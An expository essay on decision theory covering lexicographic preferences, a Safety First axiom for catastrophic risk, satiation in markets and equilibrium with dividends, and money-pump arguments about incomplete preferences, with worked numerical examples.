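An example shows that the condition matters. Suppose an agent fears an endless series of disasters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It prefers whichever lottery has the lower chance of disaster 1. If they tie, it prefers the one with the lower chance of disaster 2, and so on. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But for every n, the first n disasters require n levels, so no finite list represents the agent's preferences. The mathematics for such cases comes from Hausner and Wendel's *Ordered vector spaces*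 (1952). *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses their term for the infinite lists, "lexicographic function spaces".

The gap affects the general theorem that Shakerinava and colleagues go on to prove about sequences of events, because there are infinitely many possible sequences. It does not affect their main result about safety, which adds an assumption that limits the number of levels to two.

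### One infinitely bad outcome

That assumption concerns a single disaster. Call an outcome safe if the agent is not indifferent between it and the disaster, and call a lottery safe if all its outcomes are. The Safety First axiom requires that, for any safe lotteries p and q and any ε > 0,

ε × disaster + (1 − ε) × p ≺ q.

The agent prefers q to a gamble between p and the disaster, however good p is, however bad q is and however small the chance ε of disaster is. The axiom contradicts the Archimedean axiom. If p ≻ q and both are safe, the gamble is worse than q if it includes any chance of disaster and better than q if it includes none, so the agent is never indifferent between the gamble and q.

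Shakerinava and colleagues assume the first three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for all lotteries, the Archimedean axiom for safe lotteries only, and Safety First. They also assume that the agent prefers some safe outcome to another. Then two levels of utility are enough, even with infinitely many safe outcomes. The disaster has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary cardinal utility.

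Take two lotteries:

- Lottery A has a 0.001 chance of disaster and otherwise gives a utility of 100. Its expected utility is (−0.001, 99.9).
- Lottery B has a 0.002 chance of disaster and otherwise gives a utility of 1,000,000. Its expected utility is (−0.002, 998,000).

The agent prefers A, because −0.001 is greater than −0.002. The second numbers never come into it.

Safety First compares a risky lottery with a safe one, whereas A and B are both risky, so applying it here requires independence. Both lotteries have at least a 0.001 chance of disaster, and independence lets us set that shared part aside. In the remaining 0.999, A gives 100 for certain, while B gives the disaster with probability 1/999 and otherwise 1,000,000. By Safety First, the agent prefers the certain 100, so by independence it prefers A to B.

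Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second number as expected utility given safety, but their formula multiplies this by the probability of safety, so A gets 99.9 and not 100. The ranking is the same either way, because the second number matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal.

John Chipman proposed a similar structure for investors in 1971. In the version that Blume and colleagues present, the first utility is 0 if the investor is ruined and 1 otherwise, and the second increases with wealth. The investor first minimises the chance of ruin, then maximises expected wealth among the portfolios that tie for the lowest chance. Chipman also considered investors who first maximise their chance of reaching some target level of wealth. He suggested that this could explain why the same person may buy both insurance and gambles.

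### Why a large penalty is not enough

Under certainty, we don't need two levels, because we can give the disaster a low enough utility on a single scale. If safe outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1,000,000, then a utility of −1 puts the disaster below all of them.

To rank lotteries, we need a much larger penalty. Let the disaster have utility −λ. Lottery A then has expected utility 99.9 − 0.001λ and lottery B has 998,000 − 0.002λ, so A ranks higher only if λ is greater than 997,900,100. A penalty of a billion would be enough for this pair, but not if we made B's extra risk small enough and kept everything else the same.

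| B's chance of disaster | B's expected utility at two levels | A beats B on one scale only if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | (−0.002, 998,000) | 997,900,100 |
| 0.0011 | (−0.0011, 998,900) | 9,988,001,000 |
| 0.00101 | (−0.00101, 998,990) | 99,889,010,000 |

The agent prefers A in every row, but the penalty of a billion produces the wrong ranking in the second and third. For any finite λ, the prize outweighs a small enough difference in risk. Kohli and Jedidi's condition for a weighted sum cannot be met here because it depends on the smallest possible difference on the higher criterion, and probabilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

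No real-valued function can represent the agent's ranking of all lotteries, even one that isn't an average of utilities. Debreu's argument applies to lotteries as it did to bundles, with the probability of safety in place of medicine and two safe outcomes of different value in place of the two levels of music. The disaster and those two safe outcomes are enough for the argument, although a utility function can represent the agent's ranking of the three outcomes themselves.

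If the agent will face only a known, finite set of lotteries, there is a smallest difference in risk among them, so a large enough penalty will rank them correctly. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single scale may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But a penalty cannot guarantee the right ranking for lotteries that nobody has yet specified.

Strict priority for safety also differs from a limit on risk in that it never violates independence. Suppose an investor rejects any lottery with more than a 1% chance of ruin and otherwise maximises expected wealth. She prefers a lottery with a 1% chance of ruin and a 99% chance of 1,000 to a certain 100. Now suppose she chooses between the same two options before a coin toss. On tails she gets the option she chose, and on heads she gets a third lottery with a 1.2% chance of ruin. Her total chance of ruin is 0.6% if she chooses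 the certain 100 and 1.1% if she chooses the risky lottery, so she must now choose the certain 100. This reversal violates independence, because the heads branch is the same whichever option she chooses. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained decision problems in general violate both independence and the Archimedean axiom, whereas lexicographic ones violate only the Archimedean axiom.

### Lexicographic probabilities

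So far the agent has had several utilities and one probability for each outcome. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel also developed a theory in which the agent has one utility and a ranked list of probability distributions, which they call a lexicographic probability system. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution and compares the results lexicographically. Each possible state of the world must have a positive probability in at least one distribution, so the agent treats no state as strictly impossible. A state with zero probability in the first distribution and a positive probability in the second is infinitely unlikely, but the agent still takes it into account when options tie under the first distribution.

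Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives an example with two states. The first distribution gives each state a probability of 1/2, and the second gives state 1 a probability of 1. A bet that pays 1 in state 1 has expected utilities (1/2, 1), and a bet that pays 1 in state 2 has (1/2, 0), so the agent prefers to bet on state 1. But if the bet on state 2 pays 1.01, its expected utilities are (0.505, 0), and the agent prefers it. State 1 is therefore more likely than state 2, but by less than any positive real number.

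Lexicographic utilities and lexicographic probabilities have opposite effects on how an agent treats unlikely disasters. Under Safety First, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster outweighs any prize. An agent with lexicographic probabilities will accept a terrible loss in an infinitely unlikely state to gain a cent in a state it expects.

Game theorists need such probabilities because strategic reasoning often depends on events that nobody expects. Consider a shop that threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. The rival believes the threat and stays away, so the shop earns 100. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Yet if the rival did open, the shop would earn 0 by fighting and 50 by sharing the market, so the threat is not credible. Ordinary expected utility doesn't reveal this problem, because the shop gives the rival's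 entry a probability of zero, which makes both plans worth 100.

If the shop also has a second distribution, in which the rival enters for certain, the plan to fight has expected utilities (100, 0) and the plan to share has (100, 50). The shop then prefers to share, so the equilibrium based on an empty threat disappears.

Reinhard Selten first showed that a Nash equilibrium can depend on implausible plans for situations that never arise, and theorists have since proposed several stricter definitions of equilibrium. Blume and colleagues used lexicographic probabilities to characterise two of these, Selten's perfect equilibrium and Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium. David Kreps and Robert Wilson built a related idea into their sequential equilibrium, which requires each player to have beliefs at every point in the game, including points that should never be reached. Under one of their conditions,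 players have a ranked series of hypotheses about how everyone plays, and form their beliefs from the highest-ranked one that gives the situation a positive probability.

The ranked list also solves a problem with updating on new evidence. An agent normally divides by the prior probability of the evidence, which is impossible if that probability is zero. Halpern explains that an agent with a lexicographic probability system discards every distribution that gave the evidence zero probability and updates the others in the usual way.

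Cruz Sanchez (2016), in *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, extends the theory to infinitely many levels and lets the agent's attitude to risk vary between them. An investor could then be more cautious about what happens in a catastrophe than in ordinary times. But the extension requires Cruz Sanchez to assume in his axioms that a suitable hierarchy of events exists, whereas Blume and colleagues derive their hierarchy of distributions by weakening the Archimedean axiom.

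### Combining the two, and infinitesimals

An agent may rank both its wants and its hypotheses. Suppose it puts safety before wealth and thinks one state infinitely more likely than another. Neither the theory of ranked wants nor the theory of ranked hypotheses determines by itself whether safety in the unlikely state comes before wealth in the likely one.

Peter Fishburn and Irving LaValle developed a theory in the 1990s that can represent either answer. Each outcome has a list of utilities, as in Hausner's theorem, and each state has a matrix of numbers in place of a single probability. To evaluate an option, we multiply each state's matrix by the list of utilities for what the option gives in that state, then add up the results:

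value = P₁u(x₁) + P₂u(x₂) + … + Pₘu(xₘ),

where Pᵢ is the matrix for state i and xᵢ is what the option gives there. The values are lists, which the agent compares lexicographically. Each column of a matrix belongs to one of the agent's wants, and the row of the first non-zero number in that column fixes the level at which the want begins to count in that state. If safety in the unlikely state enters at the second row and wealth in the likely state at the third, safety comes first.

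Both simpler theories are special cases. With one utility, each matrix is a single column and acts as a lexicographic probability. With several utilities and ordinary probabilities, each matrix multiplies every level by the same number, which gives Hausner's representation. Fishburn and LaValle need a weakened Archimedean axiom to keep the number of levels finite.

Pedersen and Alexander remove that limit by changing the kind of number. They represent values by power series in an infinitesimal ε,

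a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε² + …,

and count a series as positive if its first non-zero coefficient is positive. Lottery A is then worth −0.001 + 99.9ε and lottery B is worth −0.002 + 998,000ε. The difference, 0.001 − 997,900.1ε, is positive, so A is better. This is Rizza's r + εs applied to lotteries. The exponents need not be whole numbers and can come from a much larger ordered system, which makes room for infinitely many levels. Unlike lists, the series can also be multiplied and divided by one another, much like ordinary numbers.

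Infinitesimals can replace lexicographic probabilities too. We can combine two ranked distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, into the single probability μ₀ + εμ₁, rescaled to total 1, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. Halpern proves that, with finitely many states, lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities can represent exactly the same rankings of bets. With infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities can represent some rankings that lexicographic ones cannot.

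Pedersen and Alexander also start from a different axiom, coherence, which generalises Bruno de Finetti's requirement that an agent's bets never combine into a guaranteed loss. They prove that a complete ranking of a suitably rich set of gambles is coherent if and only if expected values in some extension of the real numbers represent it and respect the relevant form of dominance. The proof doesn't assume transitivity, but any coherent ranking of this kind is transitive. The Archimedean axiom does not follow, so an agent can give one want strict priority over another without exposing itself to a guaranteed loss.

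## Satiation and non-satiation

Economists usually assume that consumers never have enough. The assumption comes in several strengths, and a fairly weak version is sufficient for most of the theory of markets.

### Degrees of wanting more

Let x and y be bundles of goods. An agent's preferences are

- strongly monotone if it prefers y to x whenever y has at least as much of every good and more of at least one;
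- monotone if it prefers y to x whenever y has more of every good;
- locally non-satiated if, for every bundle x and every distance ε > 0, it prefers some bundle within ε of x to x itself.

Each condition implies the next. For example, a monotone agent would be better off with slightly more of every good, and that bundle can be as close to x as we like. The lecture notes *Classical Demand Theory* give a counterexample to the converse of each implication.

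The agent that puts medicine first is strongly monotone, since extra music breaks ties. An agent that cares only about medicine, with utility u = x₁, is monotone but not strongly monotone, because extra music alone makes no difference to it. Another example in the notes has utility

u = x₁ − |1 − x₂|.

This agent prefers exactly one unit of music to any other amount. Its preferences are locally non-satiated because a little more medicine always helps. But they aren't monotone, because (1.5, 2) has more of both goods than (1, 1) but a utility of 0.5 instead of 1.

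The same agent is satiated in one good. If we hold its medicine fixed, no amount of music above one unit is any better than one unit. It still never has enough overall. An agent has enough overall only at a satiation point, or bliss point, which is a bundle to which it prefers no other. With the utility function

u = min(x₁, 4) + min(x₂, 10),

the agent reaches a satiation point at (4, 10), and every bundle with at least that much of both goods is another.

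This agent is at least weakly monotone, meaning it never regards a bundle with more as worse. Weak monotonicity does not imply any of the three conditions in the list, since even an agent that is indifferent between all bundles satisfies it. But a weakly monotone agent that is also locally non-satiated must be monotone. If y has more of every good than x, it also has more of every good than any bundle close enough to x. By local non-satiation, the agent prefers one of those nearby bundles to x. By weak monotonicity, y is at least as good as that bundle, so the agent prefers y to x.

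Local non-satiation can fail even if the agent has no satiation point. Suppose medicine works only in complete doses of one unit and the agent cares only about the number of complete doses. At (4.5, 0), no nearby bundle is better, though (5, 0) is. The bundles with at least four but fewer than five units of medicine form a "thick" indifference set, a region of equally good bundles instead of the usual curve. Local non-satiation rules out such regions.

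### Satiation, bounded utility and satisficing

An agent's utility is bounded if it never exceeds some finite value. An agent can have bounded utility without ever being satiated. For example, the function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of medicine, never reaches 1 but always rises as x increases. It gives 0.993 for five units and 0.99995 for ten, so the agent prefers ten units to five, and would prefer eleven to ten.

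Under certainty, where only the ranking matters, the unbounded function u(x) = x represents this agent just as well. The bound matters once the agent uses expected utility to choose between lotteries. An agent with four units for certain will then refuse to swap them for a 98% chance of a prize and a 2% chance of nothing, however large the prize, because the gamble's expected utility is below 0.98. Some theorists therefore use bounded utility to stop tiny chances of enormous prizes from dominating a decision.

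If an agent has a satiation point, any utility function that represents its preferences has a maximum there and is therefore bounded above, but bounded utility does not imply a satiation point. Satiation in one good does not imply a bound either, since the agent that wants only one unit of music can still get arbitrarily high utility from enough medicine.

Satisficing is a rule of choice, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the agent's utility function or on whether the agent could have enough. Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s for an agent that sets a standard and accepts any option that meets it. Suppose an agent with 100 to spend wants a bundle with at least four units of medicine and five of music. It finds (4, 5), which costs 65, and stops looking. If it prefers (4, 12), which it could also afford, it isn't a maximiser.

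The agent that has enough at (4, 10) spends 90 and leaves 10 unspent, but it is still a maximiser because no bundle would be better for it. Having enough is therefore not the same as satisficing, which even an agent that never has enough can do.

We may not be able to tell them apart by their choices, because both leave money unspent. We could describe the satisficer as maximising a utility function that is 1 for every bundle that meets the standard and 0 for the rest. That would fit its behaviour whenever an acceptable bundle is available, but it would imply that the agent is indifferent between (4, 5) and (4, 12), which we have assumed it is not.

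### What non-satiation does in economic theory

If an agent is locally non-satiated, it spends its whole budget. Suppose it has 100 and considers a bundle x that costs 95. At prices of 10 for medicine and 5 for music, moving a distance of 0.4 away from x changes the cost by less than 5, so the agent can afford every bundle within that distance. Because it is locally non-satiated, it prefers at least one of them to x, so x is not its best choice. The same argument works for any unspent amount, with a shorter distance if the amount is smaller. Economists call this result Walras' law.

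By the same argument, if x is the agent's best affordable bundle, any bundle y that is at least as good as x costs at least the whole budget. If y cost less, the agent could afford a bundle near y that they preferred to y, and therefore to x.

The first welfare theorem depends on this second result. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, and the amounts people want add up to the amounts that exist. By the theorem, if everyone is locally non-satiated, this equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other distribution of the goods would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

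To prove it, suppose there were such an improvement.

1. Anyone who is better off has a bundle that costs more than their budget at the equilibrium prices. Otherwise they would have bought it.
2. Everyone else has a bundle at least as good as before, which costs at least their whole budget.
3. The new bundles together therefore cost more than all the budgets together, which is the value of everything that exists.
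4. But the new bundles contain only goods that exist, so they can't cost more than that.

The second step fails if someone is satiated. Ann owns ten units of medicine, but she needs only four and wants nothing else. Ben owns twenty units of music, and his utility is the total number of units he has of both goods. Medicine costs 10 per unit and music costs 5, so each owns goods worth 100.

Ben does best by keeping his music, because 100 spent on medicine would get him only ten units. Ann can't do better than keeping her medicine, though she could do as well with less. If both keep what they have, everyone has a best affordable bundle and the market is in equilibrium. But Ann has no use for six of her units. If she gave them to Ben, he would have 26 units instead of 20, and she would be no worse off.

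Different prices don't help. Ann can always afford four units of medicine, so she has at least that much in any equilibrium. For nothing to be wasted, Ben would need the other six units and all his music. At any positive price of medicine, that bundle costs more than his music is worth. If medicine were free, he would want an unlimited amount.

### Markets with satiated traders

Ann would not keep the extra six units if she chose the cheapest of the bundles that suit her equally well. McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, makes choosing the cheapest such bundle a condition of equilibrium, which restores the second step of the proof. But Ann then spends only 40 of her 100, nobody buys the six units she gives up, and the market no longer clears.

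Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, describe the general problem. Whatever the prices are, some traders may reach satiation before they have spent their budgets. Total spending then falls short of the value of the goods for sale, and there may be no equilibrium. Dreze and Aumann propose sharing the shortfall among the traders as dividends, so that each trader's budget is the market value of what they own plus a dividend.

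This works for Ann and Ben if both goods cost 5 per unit. Ann's medicine is worth 50, and she spends 20 of that on the four units she needs. Ben receives the other 30 as a dividend, which together with the 100 from his music pays for the remaining six units of medicine and all twenty units of music. He can do no better with 130, since every unit costs the same.

Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, point out that if an agent's preferences are continuous and its set of possible choices is bounded (and includes its boundary), one of those choices must be a satiation point. They add that consumption takes time, which is limited. Satiation is easier to dismiss if we think only of money, since savings and gifts would count as further goods and few people have enough of those. Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated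 Preferences*, describes two settings in which economists meet bounded choice sets. In one, prices are fixed and people trade ration coupons. In the other, people trade chances of receiving indivisible objects, such as school places. Nobody can have more than a 100% chance of one place, so a student who is certain of her favourite school is satiated.

Hylland and Zeckhauser used the second setting in 1979 to show that a market may have no equilibrium. In their example, three students are to fill one place at school A and two at school B. The first two students prefer A and the third prefers B. Each student starts with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B, and they can trade these chances.

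- If A costs more than B, the first two students can't afford to improve on what they have. The third sells her chance of A to be certain of B, but nobody can afford to buy it.
- If A costs the same as B or less, the first two students both want to be certain of A, which has only one place.

The natural outcome is for the first two students to toss a coin for A while the third goes to B. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices*, show how dividends support this outcome. Suppose getting A for certain costs 2 and B is free. Each student's initial chances are worth 2/3. The third student spends nothing, so the unspent 2/3 gives the other two a dividend of 1/3 each. Each of them then has 1, the price of a one-half chance of A.

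According to McLennan, Mas-Colell proved the most general result of this kind for markets in which traders cannot throw goods away. It shows that there is an equilibrium in which the income that satiated consumers leave unspent goes to the unsatiated. McLennan extends this result to goods that people can discard. His proof adds an artificial good that everybody always wants, so that nobody leaves income unspent, and then shrinks its amount towards zero. *Indivisible goods and fiat money* reports Kajii's related 1996 result that dividends are equivalent to adding paper money that nobody wants for its own sake. Satiated traders are willing to hold this money because they have no better use for their income.

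Dreze and Aumann note that every Pareto optimal allocation can be supported by some combination of prices and dividends, so the theory alone barely restricts who gets what. To narrow the possibilities, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that rewards each participant according to their average contribution to the groups they could join. In markets with many small traders, every allocation given by this rule corresponds to dividends that are never negative and depend only on which trades are possible for each trader, not on the traders' utilities. A trader with a larger set of possible trades gets a larger dividend.

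Allouch and Le Van object that somebody has to hand out the dividends, which is costly and fits poorly with a decentralised market. They show that a market can often do without dividends. An equilibrium exists without them if, for each trader, some bundle that trade among the participants can't provide is at least as good as the best bundle it can. Strictly, this is a quasi-equilibrium, a slightly weaker notion that coincides with the ordinary one under further conditions. Ann meets the requirement, since eleven units of medicine would suit her as well as ten. The third student doesn't, because certainty of B is her only satiation point and trade can give it to her.

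Allouch and Le Van conclude that dividends are relevant only when all of a trader's satiation points can be reached through trade. That seems right about whether an equilibrium exists, but not about whether the equilibrium is good. Ann and Ben have an equilibrium without dividends, but it wastes six units of medicine.

Even with dividends, there may be no equilibrium. In an example by Braverman and colleagues, three people trade chances of getting three objects, A, B and C, and there is one of each. The first two people each start with a half chance of A and a half chance of B, and both want A most. The third owns C but wants only B. The second person likes C slightly more than B, so she and the third should swap a half chance of B for a half chance of C. Nobody is satiated after that swap, so there is no unspent income to share out. Yet B must cost more than C, or the third person would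 try to buy all of B. The second person therefore saves money on the swap and tries to spend it on more of A, which nobody is willing to give up.

Braverman and colleagues set prices in two currencies, the first infinitely more valuable than the second. A costs one unit of the first currency, B costs one unit of the second, and C is free. The first two people own some of the first currency, which can buy any amount of B, so only the price of A limits them. The third person has neither currency, but a dividend of half a unit of the second lets her buy the half chance of B. Braverman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists in such markets, sometimes with more than two currencies. The prices are lexicographic even though the traders' preferences are ordinary.

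### Non-satiation without continuity

Continuity and non-satiation are easy to run together, because textbooks usually assume both. Neither implies the other, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Continuous preferences | Discontinuous preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Locally non-satiated | ranks bundles by medicine × music | puts medicine strictly first |
| Has a satiation point | has enough at (4, 10) | cares only whether it has at least four units of medicine |

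The proofs of Walras' law and the first welfare theorem used neither continuity nor a utility function. Both results therefore hold for agents that put medicine first, although no real-valued function represents their preferences. (The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists do need continuity.)

The medicine-first agent spends its whole budget on medicine. At 10 a unit, it buys ten units with a budget of 100 and a hundred units with 1,000. If medicine rises to 50 a unit and music falls to a penny, an agent with 100 still buys only medicine, but gets two units. As long as both prices are positive and medicine is perfectly divisible, the agent never buys music, because it could always spend that money on more medicine.

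An agent that cares only about medicine makes exactly the same purchases, and so does one that puts medicine first and dislikes music. The three rank (4, 12) and (4, 0) differently, but nobody could tell them apart from a record of what they buy at different prices and incomes, however long. An analyst who concluded from the record that music is worthless to the agent might be badly wrong.

To detect the lower want, we need options that tie on medicine. Suppose the pharmacy limits each customer to four units. The medicine-first agent then spends its remaining 60 on twelve units of music, while the agent that dislikes music keeps the money. The agent that cares only about medicine might do either, so we would have to watch it more than once. If the pharmacy sells medicine only in whole units, a budget of 95 also reveals the lower want, because nine units of medicine leave 5, enough for one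 unit of music.

The agent still wants music, the lower-ranked good, even though it buys none. If every music shop closed, it would lose nothing, but a gift of music would make it better off. It would resell the gift to buy medicine if it could, and otherwise it would enjoy the music. It will spend its own money on music only if it can't buy more medicine, because of a ration or an empty pharmacy, or if it already has enough medicine.

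## What goes wrong when wants have no priority

An agent can want both medicine and music without putting either first. It may have an exchange rate between them, so that enough of one makes up for losing some of the other. The usual complaint about such an agent is that it gives up too much of what matters most. Or it may have neither a ranking nor an exchange rate, in which case the usual complaint is that a clever trader can take its money.

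### Wants on a common scale

Suppose the agent has the utility function

u = 2x₁ + b·x₂,

where b is some positive weight on music. If b is 0.01, one unit of medicine is worth 200 units of music. The agent will still give up all its medicine for enough music, since ten units of medicine add 20 to its utility and 2,001 units of music add 20.01. In general, any amount of music above 2L/b outweighs the loss of L units of medicine. Shrinking b raises this amount but never makes it infinite, so no choice of weights can protect medicine if the agent can get unlimited music. (Under risk, unbounded gains also allow a tiny chance of an enormous prize to outweigh a serious loss.)

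The agent's purchases also depend heavily on the exact weights. At prices of 10 for medicine and 5 for music, each unit of money adds 2/10 = 0.2 to its utility if spent on medicine and b/5 if spent on music. The agent spends its whole budget on whichever good adds more, which economists call a corner solution. If b is 0.99, music adds 0.198 and the agent buys only medicine, (10, 0). If b rises by about 2%, to 1.01, music adds 0.202 and the agent buys only music, (0, 20).

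If the right weight is 1.01 and the agent acts on 0.99, it gets a utility of 20 instead of 20.2, a loss of only 1% by its own standards. The sensitivity would hardly matter if the formula described the agent's wants accurately. But a linear formula values the tenth unit of medicine as highly as the first, and few wants are like that.

### Diminishing returns

To find out whether the lack of priority is to blame, we can keep the common scale and the weights and change only the shape of the function:

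u = 2 ln x₁ + b ln x₂.

Each extra unit of a good now adds less utility than the one before. The agent buys both goods, splitting its budget so that the last bit of money spent on each adds the same utility. If it spends m₁ on medicine and m₂ on music, then 2/m₁ = b/m₂, so medicine gets 2/(2 + b) of the budget. That is 66.9% if b is 0.99 and 66.4% if b is 1.01. The agent that multiplies the two amounts spends half its money on each because it is the case where b is 2.

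Neither this agent nor the linear one gives any want priority, so the linear agent's extreme purchases must come from its linearity. Strict priority would not prevent such purchases. The agent that puts medicine first buys (10, 0), and it would buy (0, 20) if we reversed its priorities.

But returns have to diminish fast enough. The table shows the share of the budget that goes to medicine when we replace x₁ and x₂ in the linear formula with various functions of them.

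| Value of an amount x | Medicine's share, b = 0.99 | Medicine's share, b = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 0% |
| x to the power 0.99 | 84.5% | 42.5% |
| square root of x | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| ln x | 66.9% | 66.4% |

Even logarithms don't stop large amounts of music from outweighing most losses of medicine. If b is 1, the agent will let its medicine fall from five units to one in return for 25 times as much music. Only the loss of all its medicine is beyond compensation, because ln x₁ falls without limit as x₁ approaches zero. To protect more than that, the gains from music need a ceiling. With

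u = 2x₁ + 10x₂/(x₂ + 10),

music always adds less than 10, so no amount of it makes up for losing five units of medicine. The agent always wants more music and still trades the two goods off against each other, but its lesser want can no longer override a serious loss of medicine.

### The case for a common scale

A common scale keeps an agent's trade-offs consistent. Suppose an agent without one refuses to give up two units of music for a unit of medicine in the first week, then gives up four units of music for a unit of medicine in the second. If it had accepted the first offer and refused the second, it would have had just as much medicine and two more units of music. This is a mistake for anyone who wants more of both goods, whatever their relative importance. An agent that foresees both offers and maximises one increasing utility function of the two totals can't make this mistake.

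The scale also makes the trade-offs explicit. Someone who thinks the agent cares too little about medicine can point to the weight and argue for a different one.

These advantages don't show that every agent has an exchange rate between its wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable. They conclude that inferring a single reward function from a person's behaviour is suitable only for narrow tasks and for contexts in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

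### Wants with no exchange rate

An agent with incomplete preferences has a preferential gap between some pair of options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government gives free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not of avalanche victims. Saving your father is now slightly better than it was, because you would get counselling for your mother's death. If you had been indifferent, this would be a reason to save your father. Bales and colleagues think that at least some people would still have no preference.

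In the small-improvement test, we improve one of two options slightly. If the agent still has no preference between them, it was not indifferent before. The test also works for trivial choices. For example, you may be undecided between bowling and a picnic, and remain undecided when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

The agent that follows the unanimity rule never ranks one want against the other, so it has a gap between (4, 12) and (3, 14). Adding a unit of music to the first bundle doesn't close the gap, since (4, 13) still has more medicine and less music than (3, 14). No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give (3, 14) the same number as both (4, 12) and (4, 13), although the agent prefers (4, 13) to (4, 12).

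Bales and colleagues also argue that finite minds can't be expected to have complete preferences, because there are infinitely many outcomes to rank. Johan Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an agent needs only a method for ranking any two options when it compares them, just as a calculator needs a method for adding rather than a list of every sum. This answers the worry about storing infinitely many rankings. But the agent with the gap between (4, 12) and (3, 14) also has a method, and by that method neither bundle is at least as good as the other.

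### The money pump

If incomplete preferences were certain to make an agent lose, the agent would have a strong reason to complete them. Suppose the agent has (4, 12). A trader offers to swap it for (3, 14), and then to swap (3, 14) for (4, 11). The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both. It then has one less unit of music than it started with and has gained nothing in return. According to Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Ruth Chang suggested this sequence in 1997. Gustafsson calls it the single-souring money pump because the last bundle is a slightly worse, or "soured", version of the original.

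In a version that Bales and colleagues describe, the agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, and then swaps B+ for A. It now has A again but ten cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Unlike the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, this agent doesn't prefer the result of every swap, and it can refuse any swap where it has no preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and admits that it is a poor scheme for the trader, who may end up only exchanging (3, 14) for (4, 12).

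Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. An agent that has given up (4, 12) for (3, 14) will then refuse (4, 11). He argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose it turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. It would not have done so if it preferred A to both. Now suppose it prefers A to B, so the policy requires it to choose C. If it preferred B to C, then by transitivity it would also prefer A to C, and it would not have turned A down.

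Gustafsson thinks an agent should not use such a policy. Once it has given up (4, 12), that bundle is no longer available, and he compares letting it influence the next choice to throwing good money after bad. He assumes that only the options still open should matter. On that assumption, choosing (4, 11) over (3, 14) is not irrational. Accepting both swaps clearly is irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. He concludes that an agent should not take a path that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better.

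The precaution defeats the single-souring pump, but it exposes the agent to another. The agent has (4, 12) and knows that it will get up to four offers, in this order, and that accepting one ends the sequence:

1. (4, 11)
2. (4, 10)
3. (3, 14)
4. (3, 13)

If it refuses all four, it keeps (4, 12). It decides about the first offer by working backwards from the fourth. It might accept the fourth offer, since it has no preference between (3, 13) and (4, 12). Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting (3, 13) instead of (3, 14), with no chance of anything it prefers to (3, 14), so it would accept the third. At the second offer, it would therefore choose between (4, 10) and (3, 14), and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting (4, 10) instead of (4, 11), with no chance of anything it prefers to (4, 11). So it accepts (4, 11), although it could have kept (4, 12)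 by refusing everything.

This pump is forcing only for an agent that ignores the options it has turned down. Under Thornley's policy, the agent would not accept (3, 13) after refusing (3, 14), or (4, 10) after refusing (4, 11), so it can safely refuse the first offer. The dispute depends on whether a rational agent may take refused options into account. It seems that it may, because the agent uses the policy only to choose between options that its preferences leave open, and so loses nothing by following it. An agent that commits the sunk cost fallacy, by contrast, chooses something worse because of what it has already lost.

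Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If the argument for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

### Subagents

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes another way to avoid the single-souring pump. An agent can keep what it has unless offered something it strictly prefers. It then behaves like a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change that lowers its utility. For medicine and music, the committee needs one member for each good. The medicine member vetoes the swap of (4, 12) for (3, 14), which blocks the pump. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences, although infinitely many options may require infinitely many members. He compares it to a financial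 market, where traders veto deals that make them worse off. The deals the market as a whole will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, so the market can be hard to exploit without having a utility function.

The veto leaves the agent worse off if an unranked option leads to a better one. In a "single-sweetening" pump, for example, the agent has (4, 12) and can get (4, 13) only by first swapping for (3, 14). The committee vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps (4, 12) although it could have had (4, 13).

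Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that the committee would do better to complete its preferences. Suppose the agent starts with (4, 12) or (3, 14), with equal probability. It can swap (4, 12) for (3, 14), or (3, 14) for (4, 13), depending on which it has. One member or the other vetoes each swap, so on average the agent ends up with 3.5 units of medicine and 13 of music. If the members agree beforehand to waive both vetoes, the average for music rises to 13.5 and the average for medicine stays the same. The chance of ending up with (3, 14) is still one half, but (4, 13) has replaced (4, 12).

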